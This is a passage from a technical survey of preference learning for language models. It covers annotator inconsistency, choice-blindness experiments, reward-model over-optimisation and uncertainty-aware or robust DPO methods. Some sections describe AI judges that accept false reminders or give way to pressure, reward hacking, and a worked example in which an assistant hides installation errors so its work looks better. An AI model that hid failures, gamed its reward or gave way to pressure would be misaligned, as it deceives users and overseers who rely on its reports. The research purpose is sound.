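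Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 cases by hand. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which an annotator scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They labelled another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

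The researchers selected these cases for a difference of at least 15 points, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of which content people could have preferences about. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. The close link they report between type of content and type of inconsistency is therefore partly a result of how they classified the cases. Unstable ratings also do not always mean unstable choices, since an annotator who scores everything 30 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday would still pick the same response from each pair.

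For PluriHarms, the researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in closed software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
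| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The shifts in the last two rows would affect training differently. On the software question, individual annotators' answers changed a lot in both directions, but the average hardly changed, so collecting more labels would cancel out the variation. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, and collecting more labels with the second wording would only reproduce the lower average.

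Three pairs are a small sample, and only one researcher judged them equivalent. The second reactor prompt asks for maximum power output, which some annotators may have read as a less hostile aim. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much ratings would have changed without rewording. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of the paired ratings put the milder one more than 15 points higher.

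### Inconsistent annotators and lenient ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings

Annotators below the median on this measure gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

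But this ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about weapons a score of 95. A second gives 30 to a question about antique rifles and 95 to a request for bomb instructions. The second annotator has a lower average and more variance within the theme, but may give the same scores if asked again. The correlation could therefore mean only that strict annotators give high scores to whole topics while lenient ones distinguish between prompts.

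The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The test drew five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict differed from that of samples drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine both counts, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators accounts for about 11%. The simulation didn't test a randomly chosen half for comparison, and verdicts on prompts with average scores near 50 would change with almost any selection of people.

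Inconsistency varied more between topics than between annotators, and age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of it. Screening annotators in advance would therefore do little to reduce inconsistency, but rewriting questions on difficult topics might help more.

### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people choose between two faces and then explain their choice while looking at the face they rejected. In the original face study, participants missed 87% of the swaps.

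Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. For four of the pairs, the page after the choice showed only the response the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked why. Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

Someone may choose for a good reason, forget the details of two unfamiliar texts, and then trust the page about which one they chose. Wu's result therefore does not show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. Wu recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary annotation ends once the choice is recorded.

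The written reasons partly support this explanation. In 34.5% of the swap trials, the reasons matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. In 21% they matched the displayed response, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. The 21% are weak evidence that the original choice was arbitrary, because participants were asked for the merits of the displayed response, and it may well have had some.

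A better test would be to have people choose between the same two responses a second time, which Wu's participants never did. Wu notes that in earlier experiments with faces, the swaps affected people's later choices, so a false belief about a past choice can influence a new one.

Participants' choices in the experiment matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. That is close to chance, but we would see the same rate if people all had firm views and split 67 to 33 on every pair.

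### AI judges and false reminders

Wu then tried a similar trick on 15 language models, using 200 pairs. Each model picked a response and explained why, and a neutrally worded follow-up message then referred to the other response as the model's choice. Nine models almost always corrected the error, accepting it in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials.

Some models evidently relied on the reasons they had written. When the first answer contained only the choice, four models accepted the false reminder significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 52%. Six other models still corrected nearly every false reminder.

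Open pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the message correctly identified the model's choice but described the other response as much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median rate of giving way was 91%.

The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The results matter more when an AI judge discusses its verdict with a user or another model before the verdict enters the training data than when it labels each pair in a single step and never receives a follow-up message.

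### Reward models trained on reversed labels

In the third experiment, Wu reversed known shares of the labels in about 160,000 training pairs from the same Anthropic data. The average margin of a reward model with 86 million parameters halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and that of a model with 2 billion parameters halved when 33% were wrong. Ranking accuracy changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

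A smaller margin is the correct response to less reliable labels, and Wu found that highly confident wrong predictions did not become more common. If a model is well calibrated both before and after labels are reversed, its average margin must have halved by the time 25% of them are reversed. The larger model's margin did not halve until 33% were reversed, so either the model kept more confidence than the noisy labels justified or the version trained on clean labels had too little. A developer could offset the smaller margins by lowering β.

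Changes in ranking are harder to offset. The table gives the share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked differently from its clean version.

| Labels reversed | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the pairs with the largest margins | 23% |
| 30%, the pairs with the smallest margins | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Much of this doesn't show up in accuracy because changes in both directions cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed at random, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The models also relied more on length as more labels were reversed. With half the labels reversed, the rank correlation between length and score reached 0.39.

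Reversing labels on close calls did far more damage than reversing them on clear pairs. Wu connects this with choice blindness, arguing that people are most easily misled about close calls. However, a small margin means only that a reward model could hardly separate the responses, and people may still have had clear preferences. If people had been evenly split on those pairs, reversing the labels would have left them evenly split and done little harm. The damage therefore suggests that many of the labels recorded real preferences that were difficult to learn. Annotators with no preference would also pick the originally preferred answer about half the time, whereas the experiment reversed every label in the group. The experiment is therefore a better model of a shared bias on close calls than of missing preferences.

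Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the picks with a clean reward model. The benefit over a random pick shrank as more labels were reversed and disappeared at 50%. The scores that the corrupted models gave their own picks still rose with the number of responses, as any score would, because the highest of 64 values is usually above the highest of four. A developer who watched only those scores would wrongly conclude that the responses were getting better.

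### Inattention and richer noise models

Inattention could be a simpler explanation for some of these findings. A tired annotator might give a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next, or write "good response" under a text they had hardly read. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content. The first point is weak, because annotators who pass a check may still be inattentive on later items. The second is stronger for the reactor prompts, because lapses that affected both wordings equally would not have lowered the average for one of them by 15 points. For the software prompts, where the average stayed the same, inattention remains a good explanation.

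Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for all of these effects. Even the ordinary model can handle non-attitudes if it averages over many labels. Suppose 40% of people have an opinion on a pair and 80% of those favour A, while everyone else tosses a coin. A then gets 62% of the labels, which is also the probability that the next annotator will choose A.

Wording effects need an extra term:

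log-odds of choosing A = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + effect of the wording

If every annotator saw the same wording, no method can separate the score difference from the effect of the wording, because the data determine only their sum. With two wordings, we can measure how much the answer changes. In the earlier example with 70% and 45%, the midpoint of the two margins is 0.32, and the wordings shift the margin by 0.52 in opposite directions. But treating that midpoint as the true preference assumes that both questions deserve equal weight. Someone has to decide whether the assistant should give the answer people call more helpful or the one they would rather receive.

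Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train on a choice someone makes in 75% of contexts, but they object to treating that choice like a non-attitude or a reaction to surface wording. They add that standard noise models cannot handle a bias towards leniency. This part of their reply depends on their measure of inconsistency, which is questionable.

### Changing how annotators answer

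The simplest proposal is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20, the estimated consistency of someone who makes the same choice 80% of the time is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so the check can identify only very erratic annotators.

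They would also reword 10% to 15% of the items and show different versions to different people. Writing equivalent versions is difficult. In one of their examples, they treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as the same question, although an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a check that compares people's direct choices with the order implied by their ratings, so it needs no rewording.

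A third proposal is to let annotators say that they are unsure or cannot judge. Meta's scale for Llama 2, as *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes it, combined "negligibly better" and "unsure" in one option, so it did not distinguish annotators who judged two answers almost equal from those who could not judge. A separate "unsure" option can raise the model's confidence as well as lower it. In the example where 60% of people toss a coin, letting them opt out and dropping their answers would raise A's share from 62% to 80% and the best margin from 0.49 to 1.39, but the 80% would describe only people with an opinion rather than everyone who will use the assistant.

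Developers can also ask annotators how sure they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". These figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, so we can't tell from its results what the other pairs would have added. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, dropping the pairs that annotators were least confident about raised DPO's win rate by only half a percentage point.

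Better interfaces may make labelling more pleasant without improving the model. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people were more satisfied judging a list of options than comparing pairs. There is no evidence yet that repeating and rewording items produces a better trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency would help.

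Changing the question and training the annotators have improved what a model learned, but only in a simple computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a delivery vehicle on a grid earns and loses points, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. The researchers had set the points, so they could check whether a reward function learned from people's choices led to good driving.

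People can judge such a stretch by the points it collects or by the quality of its decisions. These can differ, since buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) changed the algorithm's assumption about which criterion people use, and found that decision quality predicted their choices better than points did. The later study instead tried to make people follow whichever criterion the algorithm assumed.

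One experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The neutral version asked which path they preferred. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices significantly towards paths that collected more points, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Reward functions learned from answers to either new question led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from answers to the neutral question.

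Explicitly training people to judge by decision quality or by collected points, with ten people per group, strongly shifted their choices towards the criterion they were taught. The learned reward function improved after training in decision quality but got worse after training in collected points. When people learned a criterion in one game and applied it in another, both learned reward functions improved, although training in decision quality no longer measurably shifted choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect those participants were tired. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote one criterion moved people significantly towards a different one.

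These participants knew what counted as success because the researchers had taught them the points. Someone comparing two answers about a family quarrel has no such list of points. Teaching that person a criterion would make the labels more consistent, but it would also partly determine the preference the labels are supposed to record.

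## Comparisons that cover too few responses

Better questions can improve the labels on the pairs that annotators see, but they add no information about responses that annotators never see. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, annotators compare only A with B, and two thirds of them prefer A. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and at β = 1 it is smallest when that ratio is 2. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 minimizes the loss, but so does one with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, which almost always gives a response that no annotator has judged.

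RLHF does distinguish between these policies, because its reward model gives C a score and its KL penalty applies to everything the policy generates, including C. Suppose the reward model has the correct margin of 0.69 between A and B, and scores both B and C at zero. The RLHF objective is then 0.22 for the policy that favours A and −0.93 for the policy that favours C. The order reverses only if the reward model scores C at least 1.3 above B. No label rules that out, so the result depends on how accurately the reward model scores C.

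### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference is general. DPO's guarantee requires that, for some number G, no policy could give any response more than G times as often as the reference policy does. The reference policy must therefore give every possible text a probability of at least 1/G, and the possible shortfall in the objective grows in proportion to G. For texts of hundreds of words, G would be astronomically large. RLHF needs the condition only for policies near the reference. Its trained policy stays within a KL distance of 2R/β from the reference if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R.

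Their counterexample for DPO has two responses that the reference policy gives and a third that it never gives. Suppose DPO has learned the scores of the first two almost perfectly, but both are too low by 0.1, and β is 0.1. The policy then gives those two responses only e^(−1), or 37%, of the time, and gives the third the remaining 63%. RLHF would never produce this policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite. The example proves only that DPO's loss permits such a policy, and training may not find it.

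In a real network, the effect of training on uncompared responses depends on the shared parameters. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a policy whose three responses lie along a line, for instance from little to moderate to great detail. Suppose all three start equally likely, annotators compare only the first two, and two thirds prefer moderate detail. At β = 1, training makes moderate detail twice as likely as little detail, and the shared parameters then make great detail twice as likely as moderate detail. The probabilities become 14%, 29% and 57%, so the response that most annotators chose is now less likely than before training. This is an improvement if people want still more detail, but a mistake if the most detailed answer rambles.

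Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty, measured on the policy's own responses, to the DPO loss. HyPO needs to generate text during training but doesn't need a reward model or extra labels. In a summarisation test with Pythia 2.8B, it lowered the KL distance from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. In earlier work on the same task, reinforcement learning with a reward model had higher win rates than HyPO.

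Even a penalty on the policy's own output does not rule out bad guesses. A KL distance of 10 is modest by the standard of those experiments, but it allows a policy to give one response half the time even if the reference policy gives it only once in two billion attempts. Annotators will almost certainly not have seen that response.

### From a bad guess to over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training searches for high scores and finds responses that the reward model has overrated. Suppose the true quality of ordinary responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One response in a thousand has a strange format that no annotator compared. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model scores it 6. A developer uses best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

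| Responses to choose from | Strange response chosen | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.1 |

The reward model is right about 99.9% of responses, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly notice the fault.

Ordinary errors spread evenly over all responses would not cause this decline. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, selecting for a higher score always raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. When quality and error have equal variance, quality rises half as much as the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews other distributions. Optimisation keeps helping if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Poor coverage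 can cause extreme errors because no labels correct the scores of the responses left out.

### Scaling experiments of 2022 and 2024

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline at OpenAI. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these and optimised against them with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the true score followed

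best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. They fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. By these formulas, the whole benefit is gone at four times the peak's KL distance with best-of-n, and at about seven times with reinforcement learning.

Every training label in this experiment was correct, so neither mistakes nor disagreement caused the decline. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. Four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve true quality at a given distance from the reference, although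 the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

DPO policies show the same rise and fall, as they did in Tang and colleagues' tests, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. With a low β, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well when GPT-4's win rates replaced the true score. A model's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost useless for predicting the quality of its summaries. The researchers attribute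 the decline to the fact that the loss does not determine the probability of responses outside the data, as in the opening example.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Neither experiment produced a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026 from a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL distance of K from the reference, no method can gain more than

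s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the chance that a given response is suitable for a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing well among the responses that annotators saw. The formula implies that the KL allowance should grow as log M. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

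The reward model in the proof gives every uncompared response the average score. Optimising too far against it wastes effort but does not lower true quality, because its predictions are correct on average, even for the responses the policy selects. True quality can fall only if a reward model rates unfamiliar responses as unusually good without evidence. Real networks do this because they extend patterns such as "longer is better" beyond the data.

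The √(log M) growth in the tests described earlier also held for a 4-billion-parameter reward model, and when Aouad and colleagues reweighted a fixed policy's responses instead of picking the best one. They did not train policies or use human preferences, so their work supports the rule about data more strongly than the 2022 curves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists in RLHF, DPO and best-of-n sampling.

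### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose 1,000 people compare A with B and split evenly, while nobody compares A with C. A reasonable reward model might predict 50% for both pairs. The prediction for A and B is a precise estimate of how divided people are, and another 1,000 labels would leave it almost unchanged. The prediction for A and C reflects a lack of data. The true share of people who prefer A to C could be 5% or 95%, and 100 labels would be enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain aleatoric.

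Ignorance and disagreement call for different responses. If a developer lacks information about C, they should avoid relying on C or collect labels for it. When people are known to be divided about A and B, the developer has to decide how to serve both groups, and penalizing uncertainty does not settle that question. Methods described as accounting for uncertainty often address only one of these problems.

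### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble measures ignorance by training several reward models on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. Its members should all predict about 50% for A over B, where the labels are plentiful, but scatter on A over C. The usual way to use this is to replace each score with

mean score − k · standard deviation across the members

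where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose five members all give one response a score of 2, and give another 6, 5, 5, 0 and −1. The second response has the higher mean, 3, but with k = 1 its adjusted score is only 0.1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to limit over-optimisation. They require several training runs and several scores for each response that the policy generates. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles in 2023 and concluded in their paper's title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

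Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two versions that need less computing time. Zhai and colleagues build the ensemble from small low-rank adaptation (LoRA) add-ons to one network and train the add-ons to differ from one another. They developed this method after finding that the KL penalty alone may not prevent over-optimisation. Adam Yang and colleagues use a Bayesian reward model, which replaces fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights, again only in a LoRA add-on. They use the spread of scores under that distribution instead of the disagreement between ensemble members, then use the cautious score in best-of-n sampling. In both methods, all the predictions depend on one underlying network and may share its mistakes.

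### Penalising uncertain responses in DPO

Houliston and colleagues bring the same penalty into DPO. If u is the uncertainty of a response's score, subtracting u from the reward and repeating the DPO derivation gives

loss = −log σ( margin + u(chosen) − u(rejected) )

The loss pushes an uncertain chosen response up less and an uncertain rejected response down more. If both responses are equally uncertain, the uncertainty terms cancel and the loss is the same as in standard DPO, even when that uncertainty is high.

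To avoid this, their preferred version multiplies the reward by e^(−u/c), where c is a constant, instead of subtracting u. This shrinks uncertain rewards towards zero, which is cautious only for positive rewards. An uncertain reward of −2, for example, might rise to −1. The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so the choice of zero point can determine whether the penalty lowers or raises a reward.

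They tested both versions on GPT-2 Medium with Anthropic's dialogues and five reward models, each trained on 90% of the data. The average score was −0.03 before preference training, 0.00 with DPO, 0.02 with the best subtractive setting and 0.10 with the best multiplicative one. The responses that annotators had chosen averaged 0.31. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain training-style responses, DPO scored −0.27 and the same multiplicative setting scored −0.08. But the same five models supplied the uncertainty estimates and scored the answers, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to those models' scoring.

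Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, estimate ignorance from the number of comparisons instead. They lower each response's score by a radius κ, chosen so that the true score is very probably within κ of the estimate, and the best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (score − κ) / β )

A developer can apply this correction to a finished DPO model without retraining it. If annotators compared A with B 1,000 times and B with C 10 times, C's radius is about twice as large as A's or B's. The theorem requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the responses, so the method cannot be used if nobody ever compared C. The formula would then give C a radius of zero and no penalty.

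In a simulated grid with safe and risky moves, the correction raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced safety violations by 73%. Counting comparisons is much harder for free text, where almost every response is unique. The language-model test therefore replaced the counts with a score based on DPO's margins, and ranking accuracy stayed at 58%.

Chi-squared regularisation uses distance from the reference policy as a proxy for ignorance. It replaces the logarithm in the KL penalty with the ratio π/π₀, minus 1. In the earlier example, half the answers are a response that the reference policy gives once in two billion attempts. The KL penalty there is 10, but the chi-squared penalty is nearly 500 million. The method needs no extra models or labels, only a change to the DPO loss. Houliston and colleagues report that Audrey Huang and colleagues proved it makes more efficient use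 of limited data. However, it also penalises moves towards excellent responses that are rare under the reference policy.

Reward-model distillation replaces DPO's labels with the scores of an explicit reward model and trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's margin on each pair. This finite target stops the margin from growing without limit when a pair has only one label, but the developer must train a reward model first. The policy also learns the reward model's estimates, however uncertain, and the method measures that uncertainty only if the developer uses several reward models. According to Song and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues add a penalty to this method, measured on the reference policy's responses. Such a penalty grows as the policy gives less probability to responses that the reference policy was likely to produce. In the opening example, it would be 0.24 for the policy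 that favours A and 1.75 for the one that favours C.

### Preparing for the worst plausible preferences

The methods described so far lower the scores of uncertain responses. Distributionally robust methods instead define a set of plausible preference probabilities and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. Earlier versions for DPO also let the prompts and responses vary. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object that this trains the policy for very unlikely prompts and creates optimization problems that developers can solve only approximately.

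Their method, DPO-PRO, changes only the preference probability. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the loss uses the least favourable share p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ sets the degree of caution. The worst p lies in whichever direction contradicts the policy's current preference. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.03, a policy that favours A trains as if only 62% of annotators did, so the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Any share between 41% and 59% gives a best margin of zero. The computation adds almost nothing to the cost of DPO.

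DPO-PRO requires vote shares or estimated probabilities. When q is 0 or 1, the allowed change is zero, so for pairs with a single label it is identical to DPO and sets no limit on the margin. A pair with three unanimous votes also gets no penalty, although three votes are weak evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

DPO-PRO treats a 70% share the same way whether it comes from ten votes or ten thousand, so it adjusts for disagreement among voters but not for how few votes there are. Kim and colleagues argue that more data will not remove the noise in human preferences, and this is often true for matters of taste. But if a large sample shows that 70% of users prefer A, and future users will resemble them, the correct prediction is 70%, and lowering it to 62% makes the model underconfident. Lowering it makes sense if the labels may have a systematic bias or the users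 may change.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small model, on UltraFeedback. They treated one reward model's preferences as the correct labels and flipped some of them. The table shows the share of test prompts on which that reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's chosen response. DrDPO is one of the earlier robust methods.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
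|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

They state that DPO-PRO beats the other two methods at every noise level, but it loses to both at 30%. It beats them at 60% because it learns almost nothing from the misleading labels. Flipping labels at that rate reverses the majority and leaves every share between 40% and 60%, and with ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for all shares between 35% and 65%.

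Their other test asked a model to turn instructions from health workers, such as prioritizing young and low-income mothers, into formulas for allocating phone calls. With unaltered labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. It is hard to see why flipping labels should have helped DPO-PRO so much, and a single language model judged the comparisons.

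Robust Nash alignment applies the worst-case idea to Nash learning, which looks for the policy that is hardest to beat. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, give the opponent a second weapon. It picks a rival policy π′ and also shifts the preference probabilities P within a limit:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ and P of P(π over π′)

with KL penalties for both policies. The limit ρ is a budget for the total KL divergence from the estimated preferences, shared among all pairs of responses. A budget of 0.1 is enough to turn one 70% majority into an even split, or more than a hundred majorities of 52%. The opponent therefore attacks narrow majorities first, and the trained policy learns not to depend on them. The budget can represent estimation error, which more labels would reduce, or differences between groups of users, which would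 remain.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the robust policy on 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses. Majority preferences among the responses formed a cycle, with one narrow majority and two solid ones. When the budget in training matched the budget in testing, the robust policy closed 91% to 97% of the gap between ordinary Nash learning's worst-case result and the best possible one. They also trained Qwen 1.5B to summarise posts and had three outside language models compare its summaries with those of ordinary Nash learning. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and tied in the other. The judges had played no part in training, so this is some evidence that the policy still performs well when preferences change.

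The problem is too hard to solve directly, so the algorithm solves an approximation with four interacting parts: the policy, a rival policy, the shifted preferences and a weight that enforces the budget. For language models, developers have to train the rival policy and a preference adjuster as well as the policy. The convergence guarantee covers only short lists of responses, and the worst-case number of steps includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

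### When all the models are wrong together

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. If annotators consistently preferred longer answers, every member will learn to reward length, and they will all score a long, empty response highly. Training each member on 90% of the same data, as Houliston and colleagues did, makes shared errors especially likely.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) measured how well disagreement between preference models reveals their errors. The researchers trained five models on separate sets of UltraFeedback prompts, with a language model's labels as the truth, and tested them on 37,614 new comparisons. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. In pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, the models disagreed more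 on the wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Disagreement between ensemble members is therefore a useful warning of errors, but it does not reliably guard against them. The tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of all the errors, and 8% of predictions were wrong even in the tenth with the least. The members shared no training prompts, which should make their errors more independent than in most ensembles. The test also used ordinary comparisons from a dataset, whereas training a policy against a penalised score will favour responses that all members overrate, because the disagreement penalty does not lower those scores.

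### The cost of caution

A robust method can also perform worse when the danger it guards against does not arise. In the health task with unaltered labels, DPO-PRO's win rate was 20 percentage points lower than DPO's. The robust Nash policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse than ordinary Nash learning on all 60 artificial prompts when the test budget was only 0.05. Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of budget to the developer, who can calculate it from the sample size if estimation error is the only concern, but no such calculation exists for a future change in users.

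When a policy avoids uncovered responses, the developer also can't learn how good they are. If C is the best response, the developer will never find out. Developers can instead collect labels on the responses the policy currently produces. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover the responses of the strongest models, and proposes repeated rounds of DPO with new comparisons.

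Uncertainty estimates can help decide which comparisons to pay people to label. Formenti and colleagues train two language models to search for such comparisons. One writes a response that should leave little room for disagreement, and the other writes an alternative that makes the five preference models disagree as much as possible. The preference models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold and reversed the true preference on 9.6% of the trained pair's comparisons, compared with 4.4% of the untrained pair's. They made fewer errors overall on the trained pair's comparisons (19.4% against 34.3%), but about half of those errors fell below the threshold, so the search would not flag them. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether labelling the flagged comparisons and retraining on them makes the preference models harder to exploit.

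## Evaluators who cannot see or check everything

Annotators can compare the right responses, take their time and agree with one another, and still reward the worse response because they lack information about it. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software usually sees a log of its work, but not everything that happened on the computer. Someone with three minutes to check an answer about a long story cannot reread the story. Thinking harder about the same log or answer would not change their choice, so these are not label errors in the usual sense. They also differ from hidden context, where the annotator has information that is missing from the training data.

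### What the log shows

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happened, o what the evaluator sees, and G(s) the value they would give s if they knew all of it. After seeing o, they believe that s happened with probability B(s given o). To them, the value of o is therefore

V(o) = sum over s of B(s given o) · G(s)

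The evaluator chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, with V as the score. The other assumptions favour RLHF, since there is only one evaluator, with fixed values, and comparisons are unlimited. If each s always produces the same o, the reward model learns V exactly, apart from a constant, and the best policy under RLHF is the one whose results look best on average.

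In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −3, a failure with a hidden error −5, and no attempt 0. The log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the assistant did not try. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they estimate its expected value as −0.5.

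| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

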